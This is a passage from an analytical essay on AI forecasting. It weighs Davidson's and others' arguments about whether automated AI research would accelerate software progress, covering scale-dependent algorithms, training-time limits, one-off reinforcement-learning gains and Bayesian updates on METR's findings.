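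On those numbers, full automation would sharply increase the pace of progress, but the increase would then fade, even though the ceiling is 32. Davidson is right that the ceiling only moderately affects the pace early on, but it has a much larger effect on whether the pace keeps rising. Better software could prevent the fade by adding labour more than proportionally, which the evidence from stage one would help support, or by multiplying useful experiments, as Davidson expects.

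### Training time as a separate limit

A company with enough compute for all its experiments would still have to wait for new models to finish training. Eth and Davidson treat this as a separate obstacle, since each new generation could take months to train. If automated researchers make a discovery every day but the next model takes three months to train, they will make about ninety discoveries before a better model is ready to do research.

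When the efficiency of its algorithms doubles, the company can train a better model in the same time, train an equally good model in half the time, or split the gain between the two. For progress to keep accelerating, training runs have to get shorter at the same rate as the gaps between improvements. With Forethought's median values, each doubling of efficiency takes about 3% less time than the last, and shortening training by 3% uses up only about a twentieth of a doubling. This helps explain why Forethought's forecasts hardly changed when it allowed for shorter training runs.

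The initial jump in pace uses up more of the gains in efficiency. If full automation makes software progress 8 times as fast, training has to become 8 times shorter to keep up, which takes three doublings of efficiency. At the recent rate of four doublings a year, those would take nine months, but at 8 times that rate they take about five weeks. This assumes that better algorithms can shorten the entire run, which may not be true for some kinds of training. A model that learns by doing day-long tasks needs at least a day for each round of practice, however efficient its algorithms are.

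METR's findings offer little evidence about training time. Anthropic could have doubled its pace without shortening any training run by putting twice as many improvements into each new model. This would no longer be enough at a much higher pace, because more discoveries would sit unused while the company waited for the next model.

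## Algorithms that pay off only at larger scale

Fixed hardware also limits how large a training run can get. Some algorithms help much more in large runs than in small ones. Past estimates of r, the returns to software research, come from years when training runs kept growing. If part of the measured progress came from that growth, that part would disappear once compute stopped growing, and the true r would be lower than estimated.

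Davidson illustrates such scale-dependent algorithms with mixture of experts, a design that splits a model into many parts and runs only a few of them for each piece of text. In his invented example, a training run of 10^20 operations is 1.1 times as efficient with this design as with an ordinary "dense" model, which runs all its parts every time. A run of 10^25 operations is 4 times as efficient. If a company discovers the design when it has only enough compute for the small run, and measures the gain after increasing its compute 100,000-fold, it will record two doublings of efficiency. The discovery provided only about a seventh of one doubling at the original scale, and the rest came from adding more chips.

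### Where past efficiency gains came from

The main evidence that real algorithms behave this way comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

They began by removing improvements from a small model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, all the tested changes made since the LSTM, the leading design before today's Transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

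Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. To reach an easy target, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer. To reach a harder one, which took larger runs, it needed 29 times as much. Extending both trends to the compute levels of 2023 gives most of the missing efficiency:

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 compute levels | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|
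| Switching from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 times | Yes |
| Dividing compute better between model size and training data | 3.7 times | Yes |
| Everything else they counted, including mixture of experts | 2.6 times | No |
| Together | 3,360 times | |

Counted in doublings, the two scale-dependent changes supply 88% of the total.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains ever larger mixture-of-experts models and invents nothing new. They assume that these models are always twice as efficient as dense Transformers, so the company's efficiency doesn't grow relative to that baseline, but it grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs.

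The 88% figure relies on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, points out that the LSTM results are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute that nobody tested. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the measured difference in scaling is 25% too high or too low. A bigger limitation is that the experiments left out better training data, everything developers do after the initial training, and all inventions since 2023. Epoch AI suspects that much of the recent progress came from data, partly because models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

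The treatment of mixture of experts probably errs in the other direction. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which mixture of experts has an advantage over dense models that grows with compute. The advantage is 7 times in runs of 10^22 operations in one study and 20 times in runs of 10^20 in the other. These estimates differ widely, but using either would raise the scale-dependent share.

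### The case that measured returns are too high

Because r is the ratio of efficiency growth to research growth, scale-dependent algorithms inflate it if training compute grew over the same period. Forethought estimated the size of this effect in its notes, using an earlier version of the paper that ran to 2025. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 as compute grew, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. That roughly halves the growth rate, and therefore r. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from one invention, the Transformer.

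*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up by the paper's lead author, Gundlach, points to a similar reduction. It estimates that algorithms improve about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. The 22,000-fold estimate implies about 2.8-fold a year, which is more than twice as many doublings a year.

Epoch AI argues that existing models of the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion may greatly overstate what research achieves, because they explain software progress by research labour, or by labour and experiment compute, and leave out the growth of training runs. But Ho also identifies an error in the opposite direction. Some estimates of r for language models assume that software becomes 3 times as efficient each year, while Ho's best guess is 10 times, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Going from 3 to 10 about doubles the number of doublings per year. If research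 input grew no faster than those estimates assume, r would double too, roughly cancelling the halving. Ho still thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than before, but doesn't rule it out, and gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

Scale also affects which algorithms researchers find. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) reports that three improvements that work at any scale made a small model 3.5 times as efficient, while published estimates of the Transformer's efficiency gain at large scale range from 10 to 50 times. An algorithm whose benefits depend on scale can look useless in a small test. Davidson has replied that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson agrees, but adds that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of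 advanced chips, enough to reveal effects that a truly small one would miss. Automated researchers would have the same chips, but far more ideas to test on them.

Much may remain to be discovered at a fixed scale. According to Forethought's notes, growth in compute opens up new pools of algorithms that work only at larger scale. If full automation arrives soon after a large expansion of compute, researchers may have barely explored the newest pool, and progress on fixed hardware could be faster than past progress would suggest. Epoch AI doubts that large gains at a given scale are easy to find, since people would probably have found them already. That is a fair reason for doubt about scales that researchers have explored for years, but it is weaker for a scale they have only just reached.

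### Davidson's corrected measure

In his post of 26 November, Davidson agrees that scale-dependent algorithms make a software intelligence explosion less likely. He disputes the size of the effect, which depends on how a company measures its progress. Training compute grows enormously between the discovery of an algorithm and the final measurement over eight years, but much less over one year.

In his example, which again uses invented numbers, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations. In 2026 it trains a better one with new algorithms and 3 × 10^25 operations. The company tests the 2025 algorithms at several scales and works out that they would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives a gain of about 3.3 times. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies come from calculations like this.

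The result is too high for predicting an intelligence explosion, because the new algorithms also had three times the compute. To correct for this, Davidson proposes training the 2026 algorithms with only the 2025 amount, 10^25 operations, and asking how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match that smaller model. In his example, they need 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

| Measure | Compute the new algorithms use | Compute the old ones would need | Gain | Doublings |
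|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 3.3 times | 1.74 |
| Corrected | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 times | 1.32 |

Davidson concludes that the effect is small and probably would not slow an intelligence explosion significantly. He also asks AI companies to publish the data needed to check this. Calculating the corrected measure requires data that outsiders lack on how the old algorithms perform across a range of training compute and how the new ones perform at the old scale. In his example, the extra training run would use a third as much compute as the new model, although a company could learn much of the same information from smaller runs. He and his colleague James Tillman also discuss the case for making such data public in Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

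### Whether a quarter is small

On Davidson's numbers, the correction removes 24% of the doublings, which lowers r by 24%. How much this matters depends on where r starts. Forethought's 2025 median for its overall measure of returns was 1.2. Lowering that by 24% gives 0.91, which is below the threshold of 1, so the median forecast changes from slow acceleration to a gradual slowdown. Any correction larger than a sixth would have the same effect. If the starting value were 2, the corrected value would be 1.5, still well above the threshold.

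Davidson's stronger argument is that companies probably measure progress every few months instead of every year, which leaves less time for compute to grow. His example, in which tripling compute raised the new algorithms' advantage from 2.5 to 3.3 times, implies that the advantage grows roughly as compute to the power 0.26. If a year's new algorithms arrive evenly and the company measures each quarter's batch against the previous quarter's, the correction shrinks from 24% to about 7%.

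The next table applies each correction to Forethought's median and to the range of values around it.

| How researchers measured efficiency | Cut in r | 1.2 becomes | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction needed | 0% | 1.20 | 58% |
| Every three months (Davidson's numbers) | 7% | 1.12 | 55% |
| Every year (Davidson's numbers) | 24% | 0.91 | 46% |
| Over 2017 to 2025 (Forethought's notes) | about 50% | 0.6 | 27% |

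Davidson's word "small" fits the second row well. It fits the third only if it refers to the overall probability, which falls by 12 points, and not to the median, which crosses the threshold. If the fourth row is right, his argument is seriously weakened.

However, the lower rows partly count the same problem twice. Forethought's 1.2 already includes the factor of 9/16 for the fresh, easy ideas that researchers on fixed hardware would miss, which probably covers much of the correction for scale. Anyone who starts from a company's internal efficiency figures, or from rumours about them, still has to make the correction.

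Frequent measurement also solves only part of the problem. It excludes the gains that old algorithms make as training runs grow, but each quarter's new algorithms may still include some that became worthwhile only because compute had just reached a new scale. If hardware were fixed, fewer of these would appear over time. Forethought's factor of 9/16 is meant to account for this effect, which Davidson's corrected measure captures only partly.

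Other models also put the returns close to the threshold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli finds efficiency progress "on the knife-edge", and an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. Even a small correction to that rate can therefore change whether an explosion is forecast.

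### What METR's findings can show about scale

METR measured how fast capability scores rose while Anthropic's training compute kept growing. If compute grew at its old rate and the algorithms responded to scale as before, scale added about the same amount to progress in both periods. That would make both rates higher than they would be on fixed hardware, but it wouldn't explain why the later rate is nearly twice the earlier one. However, r depends on how fast efficiency grows, and the published scores don't separate efficiency growth from the effect of larger training runs. Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress that might have separated the two.

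Steady growth in compute can also speed up capability progress if a company adopts an algorithm that makes better use of scale. Reasoning models may be an example. Developers train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and according to Forethought's notes, this training probably works much better at scale, though that is unproven. Commenting on the METR report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup should not be the same one-off improvement, arriving later.

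If that explanation is right, a single human invention plus growing compute could explain much of why the line got steeper, and the line would flatten when compute stopped growing. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up is evidence against this explanation, and METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not. But Anthropic removed METR's reasons for that guess, so outsiders can't tell how directly METR tested this alternative.

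Compute may also have grown unevenly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large and an unusually large increase in training compute. For the algorithms in Davidson's example, the correction would rise from 24% to about 31% if compute grew fivefold instead of threefold. An efficiency estimate that covers the release of Mythos could therefore need a larger correction than one from an ordinary year, even if compute stayed close to its long-run trend.

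## Stage three: how much progress extra effort buys

Davidson thinks the same amount of research has recently produced more progress than in earlier years, and that this, rather than extra research effort, explains part of Anthropic's speed-up. On LessWrong, he gave the gains from reinforcement learning as an example. In the newsletter, he instead cited METR's view that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. In both versions he infers that a given amount of effort raised capability scores by more than he had expected, and in the newsletter he calls the third stage "a bit stronger than I thought".

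Davidson keeps this update small because METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI. If AI's share is about 80%, easier progress can account for at most a fifth of the speed-up, and less if hiring also contributed. Easier progress could have accounted for more in late 2025, when AI's share was probably lower.

### One-off and lasting gains

Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error training used to make reasoning models. A grader scores many attempts at each problem, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Language models first learn by predicting large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, and at first it took little additional compute.

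Methods that use little compute are easy to expand at first. If reinforcement learning takes up 0.1% of a company's training compute, expanding it a thousandfold only about doubles the total. Expanding it another thousandfold would multiply the total by about 500. So if the first expansion brings a burst of progress, the company can't get another the same way.

The growth equation for software can show how such a burst differs from a lasting improvement. It needs one more term, θ (theta), for how easy progress is at the moment:

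growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

A one-off gain raises θ. A lasting gain could come from a lower β, which would mean that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly as software improves. The table below compares a 30% rise in θ with a 20% fall in β. It uses Forethought's median β of 0.25 and assumes that, before either change, software efficiency doubles four times a year, with labour and compute growing just fast enough to sustain that pace.

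| Software progress compared with the old pace | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off gain (θ rises by 30%) | 1.30 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Lasting gain (β falls by 20%) | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.21 |

After one year, progress is almost equally fast in the two cases, although it is slowing down in one and speeding up in the other. The two cases have very different implications for an intelligence explosion. The lower β raises r, the returns to software research, from 2.4 to 3.0. With compute fixed, it also raises the product that determines whether progress accelerates from 1.2 to 1.5. The higher θ changes neither, because the condition for acceleration doesn't contain θ. An estimate of r based on that year's growth rates would still be higher in both cases.

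A one-off gain runs out after a certain amount of progress, however long that takes. In the example, it is gone once software is about one and a half doublings ahead of its old trend. At four doublings a year, the extra pace shrinks by about half each year. At eight, it halves in about six months, and at 32, Forethought's median for the start of full automation, it halves in six or seven weeks. Faster research therefore uses up easy ideas faster, so a period of easy progress in 2025 or 2026 would do little to sustain progress after full automation.

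### How far reinforcement learning has scaled

Some forecasters expected reinforcement learning to speed up progress much more than it first did. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments that companies would scale it up so quickly that by August 2025 models could complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time. Companies did greatly expand reinforcement learning, but progress became roughly 50% faster, without any very large jumps. The length of task that models could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically.

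In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* reported a bigger change. The length of tasks AI could complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute, which fits the one-off pattern.

The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is the same rate, tenfold a year, though on newer and harder tasks. Reinforcement learning may still have room to grow, or its gains may have begun to fade just as AI's help with research grew. The second explanation fits METR's view that AI's share of the speed-up rose during the year. It also fits Davidson's small update, since it implies that the period of easy gains was real but is mostly over.

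Statistical tests on past scores can't easily show how long the gains will last. In its study of whether capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI compared a single straight line with several alternatives, including curves that keep getting steeper and separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. Separate lines allow for both a sudden jump and a change of slope. But a steeper line for reasoning models wouldn't show that the change will last, because it comes entirely from a period when reinforcement learning was growing from a small base. The slope could fall once that growth ends.

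METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out this explanation either, because a company can move compute from text prediction to reinforcement learning while its total stays on the old trend. But Mowshowitz lists the absence of strong diminishing returns among METR's central conclusions. If the gains from reinforcement learning were close to exhausted, METR would probably have seen signs of it in Anthropic's internal results, although the redactions make this hard for anyone else to judge.

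### Whether faster progress must strengthen a stage

Davidson argues that readers who doubt that AI caused the speed-up should credit more of it to stage three, since they credit less of it to AI's labour in stage one. In the first version, he wrote that anyone who accepts that progress is faster has to "update upwards on one of the stages".

Splitting the growth of software into its causes shows why this is nearly right. With Redwood Research's weights for labour and compute:

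speed-up in software progress = (labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45 × (ease)

Labour and experiment compute are measured as multiples of what their old trends would have given, because growth along those trends already produced the old pace of progress. Redwood Research also assumes that software supplies two thirds of all progress. For overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast as before, software must then improve 2.35 times as fast. The three terms on the right therefore have to multiply to 2.35, so lowering one means raising another.

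However, some of these inputs can grow for reasons outside the feedback loop. If a company hires more researchers or buys more chips for experiments, progress speeds up even if all three stages are only as strong as Davidson used to think. The first version overlooked this, but in the newsletter Davidson added an exception for cases where "non-AI inputs such as hiring or experiment compute also sped up significantly".

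The exception could be important. Tadepalli calculates from Redwood Research's model that experiment compute at twice its trend level would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. He also thinks the speed-ups reported by Anthropic's staff are far too high. He calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experiment compute, than give up its best models.

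OpenAI asked its own researchers about trade-offs of this kind and estimated that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to use the newest models instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli infers that AI makes these researchers only about 1.3 times as fast. That figure probably understates AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already useful for research. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher, though not by much.

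The next table shows how much easier progress must have become, under different assumptions, to explain METR's central estimate of 1.9. With Redwood Research's weights, the labour figure must be 3.7 if AI alone made overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

| Labour compared with trend | Experiment compute compared with trend | Ease of progress compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 times | On trend | 1.14 |
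| 3.7 times | Twice | 0.84 |
| 1.3 times | Twice | 1.49 |
| 1.3 times | On trend | 2.03 |

These figures describe the start of the faster period. Later, ideas are harder to find, and the required ease is higher in every row.

Davidson is right that doubts about stage one strengthen stage three. Someone who thinks AI multiplied labour by 1.3 and experiment compute stayed on trend must also believe that progress became twice as easy. Even if experiment compute doubled, that person must believe progress became about 50% easier. But if AI multiplied labour by 3.7 and experiment compute doubled, progress should have been even faster than METR found, so stage three would be weaker than expected.

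If labour is at 1.3 times its trend and progress has become no easier, the exception can explain the whole speed-up only if experiment compute is almost five times its old trend. That is a lot even for a company expanding quickly. Much less compute is needed if the true speed-up is only 1.4, the figure METR gets when it includes all developers' models. Doubled compute and 1.3 times the labour then explain almost all of the speed-up, and someone who already expected that much help from AI has no reason to revise any stage.

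Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose newest Gemini models have caught up with the leaders on public benchmarks. DeepMind's figures for research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. He takes this as evidence that AI's help isn't yet decisive, though he grants that DeepMind's unreleased models are probably still behind. If he is right, something else sped up progress. It could be Google's supply of compute, or progress may have become easier for every developer, which would support a larger update on stage three than Davidson makes.

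### A flawed index or a lucky year

The accounting argument also holds only if capability really grew faster. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with checkable answers, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. Training may therefore have raised benchmark scores more than it improved models' ability to do research.

Suppose a recent point on the capability index represents only half as much research ability as an older one. The same effort then produces twice as many points, so stage three looks twice as strong as it is. But each point adds correspondingly less research labour, so stage one looks weaker than it is. These two errors cancel over the whole loop, because better scores matter only through the research they lead to. Davidson could therefore be misled by such a flaw about which stage is strong, but not about the product of all three.

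The index could still mislead Davidson about how much of a speed-up there is to explain. If real capability grew only 1.3 times as fast as before, readers have much less reason to revise their views on any of the stages. Measurements of task length offer a partial check, since they don't use the index's scale and also show a large speed-up. But those tasks mostly have checkable answers too, so both measures could exaggerate progress for the same reason. A flaw in the index is therefore a reason to update less, but a poor reason not to update at all.

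The argument has a more serious problem if a run of easy gains caused part of the speed-up. Stage three would then have been stronger while those gains lasted, as Davidson claims, but it wouldn't follow that it will be stronger later. Under the earlier example's assumptions, a 30% gain that began in October 2025 would shrink to about 1% by the end of 2027 if software kept improving at twice its old rate.

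Todd suggested that an unusually large training run, or Anthropic catching up after a slow stretch, might explain Mythos. If either is right, Mythos is likewise weak evidence about lasting returns.

One-off gains can still support Davidson's argument, because algorithms have always improved partly through them. The Transformer was one, and estimates of r from past decades already average over many such inventions. Future progress depends on how often these gains arrive and how large they are. A productive year is weak evidence that they arrive more often than the historical average suggests, and automated researchers might find the next one sooner. This supports an update of about the size Davidson makes, but a much larger one would need evidence that effort kept producing more progress after the first gains from reinforcement learning had run out.

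### Naam's case for a much weaker loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks the whole loop is far too weak for an explosion. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He was writing on 27 September, more than five weeks before METR published its report. He expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology, but he doubts that even fully autonomous self-improvement would lead to a sudden explosion any time soon.

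Naam accepts that AI is already superhuman in narrow areas, but argues that real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest and that impressive numbers for AI bring sharply diminishing returns. Keeping the present pace takes exponentially more resources because ideas get harder to find, and companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. At the time, he saw no signs of runaway acceleration, and he used data from OpenAI to argue that the feedback loop was weak.

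A loop sustains itself when each improvement leads to another of at least the same size, which corresponds to a product of at least 1. Davidson estimates that the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger to reach that point, which would put its current product between 0.1 and 0.2. Forethought's median for full automation is 1.2. If stage one alone explained the difference, doubling software efficiency would raise research labour by only 6% to 12%, whereas Forethought assumes that labour would double too.

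Part of the gap may come from timing. Naam asks about fully autonomous AI, but his data come from a period when the work left to people still limited how much labour better AI could add. The value could therefore be low today and much higher after full automation, although Naam would be right to ask for evidence that it will rise enough.

METR's report most directly affects his claim that there are no signs of acceleration. With a product of 0.1 to 0.2, the loop makes software progress 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast, by the formula 1 / (1 − product). If software supplies half to two thirds of all progress, overall progress becomes about 1.06 to 1.17 times as fast. But METR's figures imply that AI had already made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast.

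That comparison is evidence for a stronger loop, but not proof. The formula describes a steady state, so it leaves out the surge in research labour when AI first takes over people's tasks. Someone who shares Naam's view could accept METR's figure and attribute most of it to that temporary surge.

OpenAI's survey, published after METR's report, gives Naam some support. Tadepalli calculates that with researchers only 1.3 times as fast, AI's labour makes overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, which is inside the range Naam's estimate implies. Naam and Davidson therefore disagree partly about whether Anthropic's experience or OpenAI's is the better guide to the loop.

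METR's findings do little to weaken Naam's claims about rising costs. Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout METR's study period, so the company's speed-up doesn't show that research could keep up that pace without exponentially more resources. The report also can't show how well enormous numbers of AI researchers would work together. In October, Naam (2026) doubted in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that large groups of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. That would mean a low λ in the growth equation, and full automation would depend on λ much more than Anthropic's present research does.

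That essay also appeared before METR's report. On 20 November, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) still cited Naam's September essay as a case against an imminent explosion. Smith, an economics blogger, published both of Naam's essays. When he introduced the first, he called himself agnostic because its case rests on many assumptions. Naam acknowledged in that first essay that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

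## Why one finding moves both forecasts, and by how much

Davidson makes his most general claim only in the second version of his post, the newsletter version. Its subtitle presents all recent updates towards shorter timelines as updates towards an intelligence explosion too. The opening paragraphs make a narrower claim, about "the recent evidence". These claims differ because people can come to expect full automation sooner for many reasons, and only some of those reasons are relevant to what happens afterwards.

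### How research labour connects the two forecasts

The connection is mostly through stage one. If each gain in capability produces more research labour than forecasters had assumed, today's AI already does more of the research. That leaves less to automate, and the extra labour speeds up the remaining work, so full automation arrives sooner. After that, people no longer contribute, and how strongly labour responds to capability determines how much each new generation of AI adds to the effort to build the next one.

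A modest change in a, the exponent that relates capability to labour, can decide whether progress fades or accelerates. With Forethought's median values for the other stages, raising a from 0.75 to 1 raises the product of all the stages' values from 0.9, where progress fades, to 1.2, where it accelerates.

Forecasters have also applied the first half of this connection in reverse. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. When METR found a larger speed-up than they expected, they shortened their timelines by the same reasoning. Redwood Research had committed itself to a similar inference in April 2026, before METR began its investigation, by saying in the title of a post that it would expect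 radically shorter timelines if Anthropic's staff really were four times as productive.

METR's finding also bears on an unusually uncertain part of the loop, which is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as AI becomes more capable. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, two of the economists who worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* called this the least certain relationship in their model. They listed several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, of experiments and of compute for running models. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Four months later, the Anthropic assessment gave outsiders their first independent estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress inside a leading company.

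### Faster progress that says little about the loop

Suppose, for illustration, that full automation is 45 points away on Anthropic's capability index. It would take three years at the earlier pace of about 15 points a year, or a year and seven months at the recent pace of about 29. This holds whatever raised the pace, as long as the pace lasts. If Anthropic had reached the recent pace by hiring a thousand excellent researchers, its timelines would be just as short. But those researchers would have no role after full automation, so their success would be no evidence that AI could keep progress accelerating without them.

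Extra chips are a similar case, because a software intelligence explosion has to happen without them. Tadepalli proposes that AI's help leads Anthropic to expand its experiment compute. This is a feedback loop, but it depends on a growing supply of hardware. He concludes that his analysis favours regulations that restrict research compute. If he is right about how much the extra compute contributed, full automation could be close while the software loop remains weak.

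Timelines can be short without a stronger loop, because a temporary burst of progress can be enough to reach a nearby milestone. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, expected the rapid growth in task length to be temporary, but still treated it as a sign that artificial general intelligence was near, with a median forecast of three years.

If AI helps only with work that computers can check, both of Davidson's updates could be wrong. Research labour could grow quickly while AI takes over those tasks, then level off, with people still choosing the experiments. Timelines for automating coding would be shorter, but timelines for full automation might hardly change.

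Forecasters therefore need to say which milestone they mean. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use the main new method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful for coding that a company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using the AI. A company could reach that point and still need people for everything else. If it later automated the rest with a new method that gave models better judgement, its experience with coding in 2026 would be a poor guide to how strong the loop was by then.

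Early gains can even weaken the later loop by using up easy improvements, which Forethought lists among the limitations of its own model. Forethought's figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. They imply that training compute grows about tenfold every two years. If faster software progress brings full automation forward by two years, a company reaches the same capability with a tenth of the compute, so its software must be ten times as efficient. That cuts the median distance to the limits of software from 11 orders of magnitude to 10. In Forethought's model, r_cog then falls from 1.2 to about 1.09, and the chance of acceleration from 58% to 54%. The effect reverses if full automation comes early because models can take over research at a lower capability than expected.

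The subtitle of Davidson's newsletter is too broad if it refers to every recent reason for shorter timelines. His narrower claim about METR's evidence is better supported, because METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's contribution to research, which would continue after people stopped contributing.

### The update in numbers

Davidson gives no probabilities, so the figures below are only an illustration. They start from Forethought's 2025 estimate of about 60% that progress would accelerate after full automation. Here a "strong loop" is one that would make it accelerate, and a "weak loop" is one that would let it fade. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

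new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence with a strong loop / chance of the evidence with a weak loop)

A probability of 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5. If METR's finding was twice as likely with a strong loop as with a weak one, the odds rise to 3, or 75%. If it was 1.5 times as likely, they rise to 2.25, or 69%.

The size of the update depends only on the ratio between the finding's probability with a strong loop and its probability with a weak one. Probabilities of 40% and 20% give the same result, 75%, as probabilities of 4% and 2%. A forecaster can therefore be very surprised by METR's finding and still have only modest reason to raise the chance of an explosion. Lifland and colleagues gave a speed-up this large a chance of less than 4%, which shows that their model of the period before full automation needed revision, but not how much more likely the speed-up was with a strong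 loop.

A ratio of 2 seems reasonable, but 10 would be hard to defend. A strong loop makes a large early speed-up more likely because AI's labour responds more to capability. But a weak loop can also produce a large speed-up when AI first takes over people's tasks, and the two cases can look almost the same for a year or more.

How far METR's report should move a forecast also depends on what evidence the forecast already included. Forethought's 60% dates from August 2025, and some evidence of AI's help arrived between then and METR's report. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic published six weeks before he wrote, already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. He made only minor updates in response to METR because he had made the major ones earlier. Suppose a reader starts at 60% and then sees evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 2, made up of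 1.6 from earlier publications multiplied by 1.25 from METR's report. The reader would have reached 71% before November and 75% afterwards, so METR's report would account for only four or five of the fifteen points.

Doubt about how much AI contributed to the current speed-up further shrinks the change in both forecasts. METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, but the 80% is not its confidence in that estimate. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the estimate, so readers have to decide how confident to be in it.

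The next table uses a ratio of 2 if AI caused most of the speed-up. If AI didn't, the finding might not be evidence about the loop at all. Or it might count slightly against a strong loop, because Anthropic's researchers use AI for nearly everything, and a small effect from such heavy use would be disappointing. The table uses a ratio of 0.8 for that case, which on its own would lower 60% to 55%. Each entry averages the two cases, weighted by the reader's confidence, after reading the report, that AI caused most of the speed-up.

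| Confidence that AI caused most of the speed-up | Chance of acceleration, if the finding is otherwise neutral | Chance of acceleration, if it otherwise counts slightly against |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 72% | 71% |
| 50% | 68% | 65% |
| 25% | 64% | 60% |
| 0% | 60% | 55% |

For someone who is 80% confident in the attribution, the increase is only three or four points smaller. At 50% confidence, it shrinks by about half in the first case and two thirds in the second. In the second case, a reader with less than about 27% confidence should lower the chance of an explosion after reading the report. But as the argument about stage three showed, such a reader may have to conclude that progress became easier, which would offset some of that decrease.

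The attribution could also be only partly right. If AI's share is 44%, as Tadepalli calculates, AI alone made progress about 1.4 times as fast, rather than 1.7 times. A speed-up of that size might be only 1.3 times as likely with a strong loop as without one, which would raise a probability of 60% to 66%.

### Why the update on timelines is larger

Davidson's argument about timelines rests on only two observations. AI already contributes more to research than he thought, so less progress is needed to reach full automation. AI is also improving faster, so companies are making that progress sooner. Doubts about how much of the research speed-up came from AI affect the first observation much more than the second, because models improved at the higher pace even if hiring caused half of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues assume that the recent pace continues without accelerating further, and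 conclude that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive by the end of 2027. Their forecast requires no assumption about what happens after that.

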